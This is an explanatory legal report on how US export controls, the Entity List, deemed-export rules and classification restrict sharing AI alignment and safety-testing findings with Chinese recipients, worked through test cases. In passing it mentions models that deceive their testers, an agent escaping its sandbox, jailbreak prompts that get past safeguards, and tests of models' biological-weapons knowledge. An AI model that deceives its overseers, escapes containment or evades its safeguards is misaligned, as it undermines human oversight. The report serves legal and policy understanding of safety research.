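# Export controls and classification as legal barriers to sharing AI alignment research with rival states

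## Which safety findings, which senders and which laws

Export controls are laws that limit what people may send abroad or tell foreigners, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Classification is a government's formal decision that information is secret, which limits who may see it. Both are older than modern artificial intelligence but now apply to it, including to research meant to make AI systems safer. A government, company or scientist may therefore break the law by sharing a finding that would make the AI of a rival state (one in military or strategic competition with their own) less dangerous to everyone. The problem is most acute between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, whose governments agreed in 2026 to open a dialogue on the subject.

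### Alignment research, assurance and the interest in a safer rival

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend, and to detect when they do not. Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what a system will do. Training rewards some behaviour, and the developer must then find out whether the system acquired the intended aim or only something that resembled it in tests. Researchers develop new training methods, tests that try to provoke failures before they happen in use, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. A safety finding is any method, test, result or record about whether an AI system behaves as intended.

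Alignment research tends to produce general knowledge, while assurance consists of the tests and documents that give grounds for trusting one particular system, usually a military one. For a program that picks out targets, the assurance file might include records of trials in fog and against decoys, an analysis of each failure, and evidence that the operator's stop command works every time. Because the file describes the weapon's weak points, an enemy could use it as a guide to defeating that weapon.

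Rival states have a stake in each other's control over military AI, even though each might seem better off if the other's weapons were unreliable. If one state's system opens fire, or reports an incoming attack, when nobody on its own side intended it, the other state cannot easily tell the malfunction from an order and may answer with force. The system's owner would then face a war it did not choose.

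There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. According to the paper, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but that pledge did not require either side to share a technique.

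Alignment methods are only partly analogous to nuclear locks. A lock does not increase a warhead's yield, but some alignment methods make a model more useful as well as more obedient. A drone that reliably does what its operators want is a better weapon. States have the most reason to share findings that prevent accidents and do little else. Bucknall and colleagues set similar conditions for sharing a technique that reliably lowers the risk of an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval. They say a state could share it if doing so reduces global risk and reveals nothing commercially sensitive or relevant to national security.

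### The forms in which a finding travels

The same finding can reach a rival in different forms, and the legal answer often depends on the form. The simplest form is an idea that one researcher can explain to another in conversation, such as that training a model on a certain kind of example stops it from hiding its mistakes. A document adds the detail a reader needs to repeat the work. Test sets and test results show how a particular model behaves. Some are hazardous in themselves, because writing questions that test a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons requires considerable knowledge of those weapons.

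Code is often the least troublesome thing to share. The UK AI Safety Institute built Inspect, a software platform for testing AI models, and the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore built another called Moonshot. An international network of government safety institutes used both in a joint trial. Neither platform contains secrets about a weapon or a power grid. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, are more troublesome because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Sharing them means handing over the whole system, as well as whatever can be learned from it about safety.

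Finally, an engineer can give hands-on help by joining the recipient's team, looking at a training run that has gone wrong and suggesting changes. This may convey more than any paper, even if no files are shared, because much practical knowledge in machine learning is never written down.

### The laws and the offices that run them

Four bodies of US law matter most. The widest is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The EAR is best known for controlling "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military applications, but under the Code of Federal Regulations it also covers purely civilian items and military items that do not warrant control as arms. BIS sorts all of these into commodities, software and technology, which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Despite this breadth, a person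 may export without a licence unless a rule expressly requires one, according to BIS's *General Prohibitions*. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science and engineering that is free of secrecy restrictions and whose results researchers ordinarily publish.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "defence articles", meaning items on the US Munitions List and the technical data about them, and "defence services". The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the rules under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). *Defense service*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, includes in its definition any assistance or training, in the United States or abroad, that helps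 a foreign person design, test, repair or use a defence article. Items that the State Department controls exclusively are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Classification rests on Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Designated officials may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they expect from its disclosure, and they must be able to identify or describe that damage. Agencies make these decisions themselves, under binding directives from the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives.

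Nuclear secrecy has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which creates a category called Restricted Data for information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. On the usual reading, such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision. This makes the Act the one part of US secrecy law that might apply to a private researcher who had never dealt with the government. The Department of Energy administers these secrecy rules and also controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles exports of reactor equipment.

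### Four questions for the sender

Someone who wants to share a safety finding has to ask whether any rule restricts the information, the recipient or what the recipient will do with it, and whether the sender has a duty of secrecy. Any one of these restrictions is enough to forbid the transfer or make it depend on official permission, even if the others don't apply.

The questions about information, recipient and use follow the EAR's own method. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do. The last fact matters because contracting with or financing a weapons project can itself be forbidden. The exporter finds the information's entry on the Commerce Control List, notes the reasons for control given there, and looks up the destination in the Country Chart. An "X" where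 the country and the reason meet means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a licence exception (a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions) applies. The same report may therefore need a licence for one country but not another. BIS calls an item's place on the Commerce Control List its "classification", which has nothing to do with secrecy.

Many items are on no control list. BIS labels these EAR99, and most can go to most places without a licence. But BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive items under the EAR without a licence, so an EAR99 item can need one solely because it is going to a laboratory on that list.

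BIS forbids anyone to knowingly send an item for certain weapons-related and military uses without a licence. "US persons", a legal term that includes American citizens and companies, face further limits, which can apply even to information that the EAR do not cover. Without a licence, they may not perform any service that they know will support a military-intelligence end user in China. An American scientist's published paper is outside the EAR, but this prohibition can still cover a contract to help such an end user put the paper into practice.

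The duty of secrecy comes from other rules, mostly the White House classification order, and an export licence does not lift it. Under that order, information stays classified even after it leaks, so an official who reads a secret test result in a newspaper is still not free to confirm it to a foreign counterpart.

### The scientist, the laboratory and the official

A private scientist with no government funding is the freest to share research. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and the executive order on classification forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The export rules do apply to the scientist, but the EAR do not cover anything already published. This helps to explain why so much contact between the United States and China runs through universities. Bucknall and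 colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner, although most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author. There has been far less contact between the two governments, and AI did not reach the agenda of a meeting between their presidents until 2023.

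If government grantees or contractors produce something they believe should be secret, the order requires them to protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

A commercial laboratory must follow the same export rules but has a weaker claim to the exclusions, because it often keeps its best findings unpublished for business reasons, and the exclusion for published information doesn't cover them. The exporter must find the right entry on the Commerce Control List, though BIS must tell anyone who asks which entry applies. Large companies also have staff in several countries, so an internal message can be an export. Microsoft, for example, has run a research institute in China since 1998.

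Laboratories are also moving closer to classified work. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that takes part could learn things about the testing of its own model that it would not be allowed to share with a rival or anyone else.

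The test of ownership or control protects independent scientists but not government officials, because what officials write in their work is government information from the start. Officials may not share it on their own judgment that knowing it would make a rival safer. But they have a procedure that private citizens lack, called foreign disclosure, which is the official process for releasing classified information to another government. Through it, a state can choose to give a rival information that it would punish an individual for revealing.

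### Seven test cases

The following cases show how these rules apply when the sender is American and the recipient is in China or comes from there.

1. A scientist publishes a paper on a training method that makes AI models follow their operators' intentions more closely, and researchers in China read it.
2. A laboratory has an unpublished report on why a certain method stops a model from deceiving its testers, and wants to send it to a Chinese counterpart.
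3. A researcher tests a model for knowledge that would help someone to make a biological weapon, and discusses the results with a foreign colleague.
4. A laboratory has deliberately trained a model to display a failure, so that others can study it, and considers handing over the weights.
5. A defence contractor holds an analysis of why a military AI system failed. Nobody has classified it.
6. A government tester holds classified findings on an AI system that the armed forces already use.
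7. An official in talks between the two governments explains a safeguard that keeps an AI system under its operators' control.

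## When an unpublished safety finding needs a dual-use export licence

A laboratory in the United States can send most unpublished safety findings to most recipients in China without an export licence. Whether a finding needs a licence depends more on who receives it and how they use it than on what it contains. The sender first has to determine whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover the finding.

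### Whether the EAR cover the finding

Items are "subject to the EAR" if they are in the United States or originated there. The rules also cover some foreign-made items that contain American components or derive from American technology. An unpublished report written in California is therefore subject to the EAR, and it remains so if a colleague in London forwards a copy to Beijing.

To count as an item, a finding must be technology or software. Part 772 of the regulations defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. "Development" includes every stage before serial production, such as design research and the testing of prototypes, so a report on how to train an AI model qualifies. A conversation, a drawing or a look at someone's screen can convey technology just as a file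 can. Software means computer programs stored in a physical medium. A program that runs safety tests on a model is software, but the written questions in those tests are better described as information.

The word "necessary" in the definition of technology leaves some room for argument. Suppose a laboratory reports only that a model deceived its testers more often after a certain kind of training. An engineer who reads this learns that a problem exists, but not how to build or run anything. If such a result is not technology, it is not an item, and the controls on items do not apply to it, whoever receives it. A laboratory would be unwise to rely on this argument once a report explains why a method works. Another developer can use that explanation to train its own models, which puts it close to the centre of the definition. A sender in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

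### Entries that a safety finding could touch

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code, such as 3E001. The first digit gives the field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the kind of item (D is software, E is technology). Under the General Technology Note, the list controls technology that is "required" for a listed item. Part 772 limits that word to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list, so a technology entry rarely covers everything known about a product.

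The EAR illustrate this with a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with methods A, B and C, and 400 or more by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required", so the entry does not cover A, B and C, even though the manufacturer needs all five methods to make the controlled product.

This is why a general alignment method usually falls under no entry. The list has no entry for language models or training methods as such. A technique that discourages a model from deceiving its testers works much the same way on a customer-service chatbot as on a model that helps design circuits, so it is not peculiarly responsible for anything on the list. The same is true of most interpretability tools, which researchers use to inspect the computations inside a model. Entry 4E091 used to cover the weights of the most advanced models,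 but BIS removed it with effect from 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the change by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Findings about some subjects, such as advanced AI chips, may need a licence. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, 4A090 covers computers that contain them, and 3E001 includes the technology for developing or producing the chips. Some researchers hope to build mechanisms into such chips that would report what computations the chip has run, so that one state could check another's promises about AI. Such a mechanism adds nothing to the chip's speed, so its design alone may not be "required" technology. However, a document explaining how to fit it into an existing chip would probably reveal parts of the chip's design that are "required" technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also describes a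 new licence requirement for the chips, and for associated software and technology, when they are going to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

Tests of a model's hacking ability can involve "intrusion software". Part 772 defines this as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protective countermeasures, and that also extracts or alters data or makes the machine carry out outside instructions. The definition's examples of countermeasures include sandboxing, which means running a program in a sealed-off environment, and laboratories often test AI agents in sandboxes. Entry 4D004 covers software for generating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software. A report that an agent escaped from its sandbox does not fit either entry, but it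 might if it also included the working attack and explained how to build others like it. Entry 4E001 excludes information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability, so a laboratory can still warn the maker of a flawed program. A "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, is text and not a program, so it probably falls outside both entries.

If two laboratories want to test a model jointly without seeing each other's secrets, the program that encrypts their exchange could fall under 5D002, the export-control entry for software with strong cryptography. Software with ordinary, widely sold encryption usually falls under 5D992 and does not normally need a licence for export to China, although it can if the recipient is military.

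In biology, entry 1C351 lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, and 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing them. A model's score on a virology test is not such technology, but the model's answers could be if they describe a workable way to grow a listed virus.

A finding that falls under the entries for advanced chips, intrusion software, strong encryption or pathogens generally needs a licence for China, under either the Country Chart or the entry itself, unless a licence exception applies. A finding that no entry describes is EAR99 and needs a licence only if the recipient or the use triggers the requirement.

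### Controls that depend on the recipient or the use

Part 744 of the EAR contains the controls that depend on who receives an item or what they will do with it. These controls differ greatly in which items they cover, and that often determines whether a safety finding needs a licence.

| Control | Recipients or uses in China | What needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (section 744.11) | Organisations that the list names | What the organisation's own entry specifies, often every item subject to the EAR |
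| Military end users and end uses (744.21) | The armed forces, the national police and organisations that support military equipment | Only the items in Supplement No. 2 to Part 744, unless BIS notifies the sender of a wider requirement |
| Military intelligence (744.22) | Intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces, and work on military equipment for them | Every item subject to the EAR |
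| Weapons of mass destruction and missiles (744.2 to 744.4) | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres | Every item subject to the EAR |
| Limits on US persons (744.6) | Military intelligence, the weapons projects above and some advanced chip making | Support by a US person, even if it involves no item subject to the EAR |

The controls on military and weapons uses mostly depend on the sender's "knowledge", which Part 772 defines broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS may infer that awareness if the sender deliberately avoided finding out. A laboratory that suspects its correspondent works for an intelligence service therefore does not protect itself by not asking.

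### The Entity List and Chinese AI laboratories

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or may well do so. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a majority of the committee can add an organisation, but only a unanimous vote can remove one.

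Two Chinese organisations that take part in international discussions of AI safety are on the list. One is Zhipu, a developer of large language models that signed the voluntary safety commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. BIS added ten companies of the Zhipu group on 16 January 2025 because, according to its Federal Register notice (2025), they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that it had always promoted AI development to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

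The other is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute whose annual conference has brought Chinese and Western safety researchers together. BIS added it to the Entity List on 25 March 2025 for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The academy criticised the decision and urged BIS to reverse it, calling AI a resource that humanity shares, like electricity (Export Compliance Daily, *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List*, 2025).

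For both Zhipu and the academy, the licence requirement covers all items subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Neither entry makes an exception for safety research. Other entries may be narrower, and some cover only items on the Commerce Control List, so the sender has to check the recipient's entry. The Entity List also includes universities, such as Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

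The committee can ease restrictions to allow joint research when the government wants it. The Federal Register notice that added the Zhipu companies also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, so that the United States and India could cooperate more easily on energy research. Because India is a partner of the United States and China is a rival, the case shows that the procedure exists but does not suggest that the committee would use it for the academy.

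Diplomacy also affects which firms are listed. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the committee had approved DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI developer, for the list in 2025. BIS had not added it, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the additions of 24 November 2026 covered a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the firm Megaspeed, over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China. An American laboratory could therefore need a licence to send a report to Zhipu and none to send the same report to DeepSeek, although officials have accused both of helping the Chinese military. A sender who has read the accusation will still find it harder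 to claim ignorance if the report ends up in military-intelligence work.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names particular organisations, and BIS has traditionally not applied its restrictions to separately incorporated subsidiaries that are not themselves listed. BIS tried to change this on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the rule would automatically extend the list's restrictions to any entity that listed organisations own by at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives an example in which two listed parties hold 30 and 20 percent, which is enough because their stakes are added together. The rule covers only foreign entities, and control without ownership, such as through board seats, does not trigger it.

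BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, alongside an extension of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS neither withdrew nor changed the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

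Suppose Zhipu sets up a wholly owned company for alignment research, and BIS has not added that company to the list. While the suspension lasts, an American laboratory can send the company an EAR99 report without a licence, as long as Zhipu itself is not a party to the transaction. If the rule returns, sending the same report to the company will require a licence.

### Military recipients and help by US persons

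Section 744.21 restricts exports to military end users and for military end uses. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item subject to the EAR. For China, it covers only the items in Supplement No. 2 to Part 744, according to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. BIS reviews licence applications for China with a presumption of denial.

The supplement in force in August 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, contains about fifty Commerce Control List entries and no EAR99 items. Most cover hardware such as bearings, lasers, aircraft parts and marine engines, together with software and technology for some of it. The entry closest to assurance work is 4D993, which includes software that proves or validates other programs and is specially designed for real-time processing equipment. A tool for checking that a vehicle's control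 program always reacts in time might qualify. A written description of the checking method would not, because the entry covers only software. The supplement also includes 5D992, which covers ordinary encryption software, so a package of test programs could need a licence for a Chinese military customer solely because of its encryption.

"Military end user" includes the armed services, the national police and any organisation whose work is meant to support the operation, maintenance, development or production of military equipment, so a private company can qualify. BIS publishes a list of military end users but warns that it is not complete and that exporters must judge unlisted organisations for themselves. BIS can also notify a particular sender that a wider range of items needs a licence because of the risk of military use. Without such a notice, this section does not require a licence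 to send an EAR99 finding to an ordinary Chinese military end user.

For military intelligence, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* extends the licence requirement to any item subject to the EAR. For China it names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but the definition covers any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, named or not. BIS again presumes that it will deny the licence. The requirement also applies if the sender knows that the item is intended only partly for military intelligence.

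Section 744.6 restricts US persons, including permanent residents and anyone physically in the United States, from helping Chinese military intelligence or providing services that they know may assist one of the weapons projects in the table. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that the 2018 statute behind the EAR requires such controls on foreign military-intelligence services as well as on weapons. The limits also apply abroad, so an American engineer in London who advises a Chinese military-intelligence unit on a model trained entirely in China needs a licence.

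The military-intelligence part of section 744.6 does not cover ordinary Chinese military units. In 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed widening both the limits on US persons and the controls on military end users. Supplement No. 2 still existed in August 2026, which suggests that the narrower approach to China's ordinary forces was still in place.

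### Test case 2: one report and three recipients

The laboratory's report in test case 2 explains how to train a model not to deceive its testers, so it is technology subject to the EAR. Because the method works on models in general, no entry on the Commerce Control List covers the report, and it is EAR99. This is true whoever the counterpart is.

The laboratory may send the report to an unlisted university group without a licence. The Country Chart does not apply, because it covers only items with an entry on the Commerce Control List. The laboratory should still check the report for material that belongs under an entry, such as working attack code or details of an unreleased chip, and remove it before sending the rest.

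The laboratory also has to consider the individual recipient, not only the university. Some professors at Peking University and Tsinghua University have also held posts at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A professor who wants the report for university research is a permissible recipient. If the laboratory knows that the professor is collecting it for a project at the academy, the academy is the real recipient and the laboratory needs a licence. A sender would therefore do well to ask why the professor wants the report and keep the reply.

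If the counterpart is the Beijing Academy or one of the ten listed Zhipu companies, the laboratory sharing the finding needs a licence and should expect BIS to refuse it. This applies even to EAR99 items, because both Entity List entries cover every item subject to the EAR. A video call in which engineers explain the unpublished method also needs a licence, since spoken information can be technology.

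An applicant facing a presumption of denial can still argue for a licence. BIS applied a stricter "policy of denial" to six subsidiaries of the Chinese server maker Inspur, listed in the same notice as the academy. The laboratory could argue that its report would make the academy's models less likely to deceive the people who run them and would not give China a new weapon. BIS could answer that it listed the academy for building AI models for defence, and that the method would probably make those models more useful as well as safer.

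Whether the laboratory needs a licence to send the report to a military research unit depends on what the unit does. Suppose the unit belongs to the Chinese army, studies software that helps commanders plan, has no intelligence role and is not on the Entity List. It is plainly a military end user, but the report is EAR99 and Supplement No. 2 contains no EAR99 items, so section 744.21 requires no licence unless BIS has notified the laboratory that it needs one. As far as the EAR is concerned, the laboratory could send the report, but it would need a licence to send it to a similar unit in Russia.

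If the unit collects or analyses intelligence for the armed forces, the laboratory needs a licence whatever the report contains, and BIS will presume denial. American staff also need a licence to advise the unit in person, even without handing over the report, because such advice counts as support under section 744.6. The laboratory also needs a licence if it knows that the unit will use the report to develop drones that can fly 300 kilometres or more.

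Oddly, the EAR can be stricter about sending a safety report to a civilian institute on the Entity List than to an army unit that is not on it. The Entity List reflects officials' judgments about particular organisations, while Supplement No. 2 consists mainly of industrial goods and related software and technology. Neither distinguishes findings that would reduce the risk of accidents from those that would mainly strengthen an opponent.

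Few laboratories would assume that they need no licence to share a finding with a military unit. Outsiders can seldom establish what such a unit does, and several Chinese military research bodies, including the National University of Defense Technology, are on the Entity List. The arms-export rules may restrict help with a weapon even where the EAR require no licence. A cautious laboratory would ask the government before sending anything.

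### Penalties for sending without a licence

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties, generally without having to show that the sender knew a licence was necessary. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to about $374,000 by 2025.

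A laboratory that gives its report away has no sale price to double, so the fixed sum is likely to set the limit for each violation, but the total can grow because BIS may count each transfer separately. BIS may also bar a company from taking part in exports, which could cost a developer with customers and staff in many countries far more than the fine. A laboratory that discovers it has sent a report to a listed recipient by mistake can voluntarily disclose the violation to BIS, which treats disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty.

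## The deemed-export rule and foreign colleagues

If someone in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, US law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". Large AI laboratories have staff from many countries, so the rule could apply to their everyday work. But a laboratory needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to the colleague's country, and most alignment research does not require one. The main exception is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

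### What counts as an export and a release

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 734*, an export includes sending an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code (the text programmers write) to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign employee may therefore run a compiled test program without receiving an export, but letting that employee read its source code could be an export.

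A "release" under section 734.15 can happen through inspection or an oral or written exchange. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, gives the examples of reading plans and hands-on training with controlled equipment. A video call or a glance at a colleague's screen is enough if it reveals controlled technology. A tour of a server room usually isn't, because the outside of a machine reveals little about how to build it.

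Code repositories are harder, because many employees can open far more files than they ever read. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that BIS does not regard "potential access" as a release. A Chinese engineer whose account can open a folder of controlled files has therefore not received them until she looks at them. But whoever gives her the password needs authorisation if they know that doing so will lead to an unauthorised release. BIS also does not count the ability to access properly encrypted files as a release, so an administrator who maintains the server but has no key has not received the files.

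### Which people and which nationality

The rule covers only "foreign persons", a term that excludes US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected individuals such as refugees and people with asylum, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*. Under these rules, a Chinese citizen with a green card can see whatever an American colleague can, but one on a work visa cannot, however long she has lived in the country. The visa holder may still be a "US person" under the separate limits on helping foreign military intelligence, which cover anyone physically in the United States.

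Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export only to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Section 120.50 of the ITAR treats it as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Suppose an engineer from Shanghai became a Canadian citizen, gave up her Chinese citizenship and now works in Seattle on a visa. Sharing EAR-controlled information with her is an export to Canada, but sharing ITAR-controlled information with her is an export to both Canada and China, and the State Department's policy is to refuse authorisation for China.

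Similar rules apply in an American laboratory's foreign offices. If the London office shows controlled US technology to a Chinese employee, BIS calls this a "deemed reexport" to China. However, section 734.20 exempts some releases to regular employees. Under one option, the employer must obtain a non-disclosure agreement and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with China and certain other countries, such as regular travel to them or a continuing salary from them. Nationality alone does not disqualify the employee. The exemption covers only organisations outside the United States, so a Chinese citizen may be allowed to see a document in London that would require a licence in San Francisco.

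### Why most alignment work needs no licence

The unpublished report in test case 2, on stopping a model from deceiving its testers, can be sent to an ordinary recipient in China without a licence. A Chinese citizen on the laboratory's staff can therefore read it, criticise it and help write it. The same is true of most work on training methods and interpretability.

The Entity List does not change this for the laboratory's own Chinese staff, because it lists organisations rather than nationalities. But the laboratory would need a licence to give the report to a visiting scientist who was collecting it for a listed institute.

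The rule matters when alignment research involves something on the Commerce Control List, such as the design of advanced chips or working attack code. Encryption software is a partial exception because a transfer inside the United States counts as an export only if it goes to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. A Chinese employee in California can therefore read the source code of a program that encrypts a joint safety test, though unpublished technology for developing the program may still be controlled.

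Critics have feared that broader AI controls would make the rule much more disruptive. In *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024), Brookings warned that universities could no longer do effective AI research if the government controlled a wide range of advanced AI. It cited a 2021 report that 72 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences were foreign nationals. No such general control is in force. However, a temporary order in June 2026 on two models made by Anthropic, an American developer, applied even to the company's own foreign staff, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

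### Test case 3: biological-weapons tests with a foreign colleague

In test case 3, a researcher tests a model for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon and discusses the results with a foreign colleague. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel examine this situation closely in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025). All three are lawyers, and two used to work at the State Department.

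Testers examine whether a model could help at each stage of making a weapon. They write short-answer questions, hold long conversations with the model about weapon designs, and set multi-step tasks that require it to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and draft the matching laboratory protocol. They may ask it to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They also record how easily a user could get around the safeguards. The laboratory ends up with questions, answers, scores and a written assessment, which may differ in legal status.

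The model's answers are the most sensitive part. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the definitions of technology in the EAR and technical data in the ITAR depend on what information is for, so it does not matter that a machine wrote it. The article describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked public models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. With help from an expert who had made such assessments for the State Department, the institute concluded that every model produced information probably controlled by the ITAR in at least one category. It did not build anything to check the answers, and it kept the categories secret to avoid guiding others, so the experiment shows that the problem is plausible but not how common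 it is.

An answer that only repeats a published paper falls outside the controls. But a model trained only on public text can combine facts from many sources into instructions that nobody has published, and a laboratory's confidential test results generally don't count as public. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to two colleagues in San Francisco, a Canadian and a Chinese citizen, who are both on work visas and have never held another nationality.

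| What the researcher wants to share | Probable legal status | Canadian colleague | Chinese colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of virology questions that the model answered correctly | Not technology, or EAR99 | No licence | No licence |
| A prompt that gets past the safeguards and contains no controlled information | EAR99 | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished answer explaining how to produce ricin or the Nipah virus | EAR entry 1E001 | Usually no licence | BIS licence |
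| An unpublished answer explaining how to turn anthrax into a weapon | ITAR technical data | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation, normally refused |

The Canadian usually needs no BIS licence because the EAR let certain biological technology go to citizens of Australia Group countries without one. The group's 43 members, which include Canada and most Western allies, cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents, so even a close ally's scientist needs authorisation to receive it. Licence Exception GOV allows some releases to foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or preventing the spread of weapons. It could allow releases to an official testing institute but not to a colleague at a private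 company.

The researcher in test case 3 can therefore discuss the scores and general lessons, such as which kinds of question the model refused, with anyone on the team. Before sharing the model's answers, the researcher has to know what they contain and who will read them.

The Americans on the team face a further uncertainty. US persons may not provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, and a researcher might worry that getting a model to describe such a weapon counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it does not, because the aim is to prevent misuse. This seems right, since a good-faith test does not assist any weapons project, but BIS has not confirmed it.

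### Licensing delays and the proposed exemption

An export licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their tests within weeks. A single round of tests might also need several authorisations, because the laboratory must consider each foreign participant and may have to apply to both BIS and the State Department. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company may then delay its model while competitors release theirs, restrict the tests to US persons, or risk breaking the law. Restricting the tests excludes many of the few people with the necessary expertise, because many of them are foreign. Laboratories also use outside testers, including Deloitte Consulting and the British government's AI institute.

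A laboratory could avoid some of the delay by applying early. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so the laboratory need not wait again for every model. But an authorisation covers only specified information, and testers do not know beforehand what a new model will produce. They may not know whether an answer falls under the EAR or the ITAR until they have read it. Advance licences would therefore suit a stable team with predictable questions better than an open-ended attempt to find out what the model can do.

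It is unclear how often these problems have stopped a test, and Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a laboratory abandoning one. The best evidence that the industry considers the problem serious is a letter of 27 October 2025 from Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane asked BIS and the State Department to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies did not need them, so that OpenAI could test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process. OpenAI had an interest in lighter regulation, and the letter also sought protection from some state AI laws, so the letter is weak evidence of how much testing the rules had prevented.

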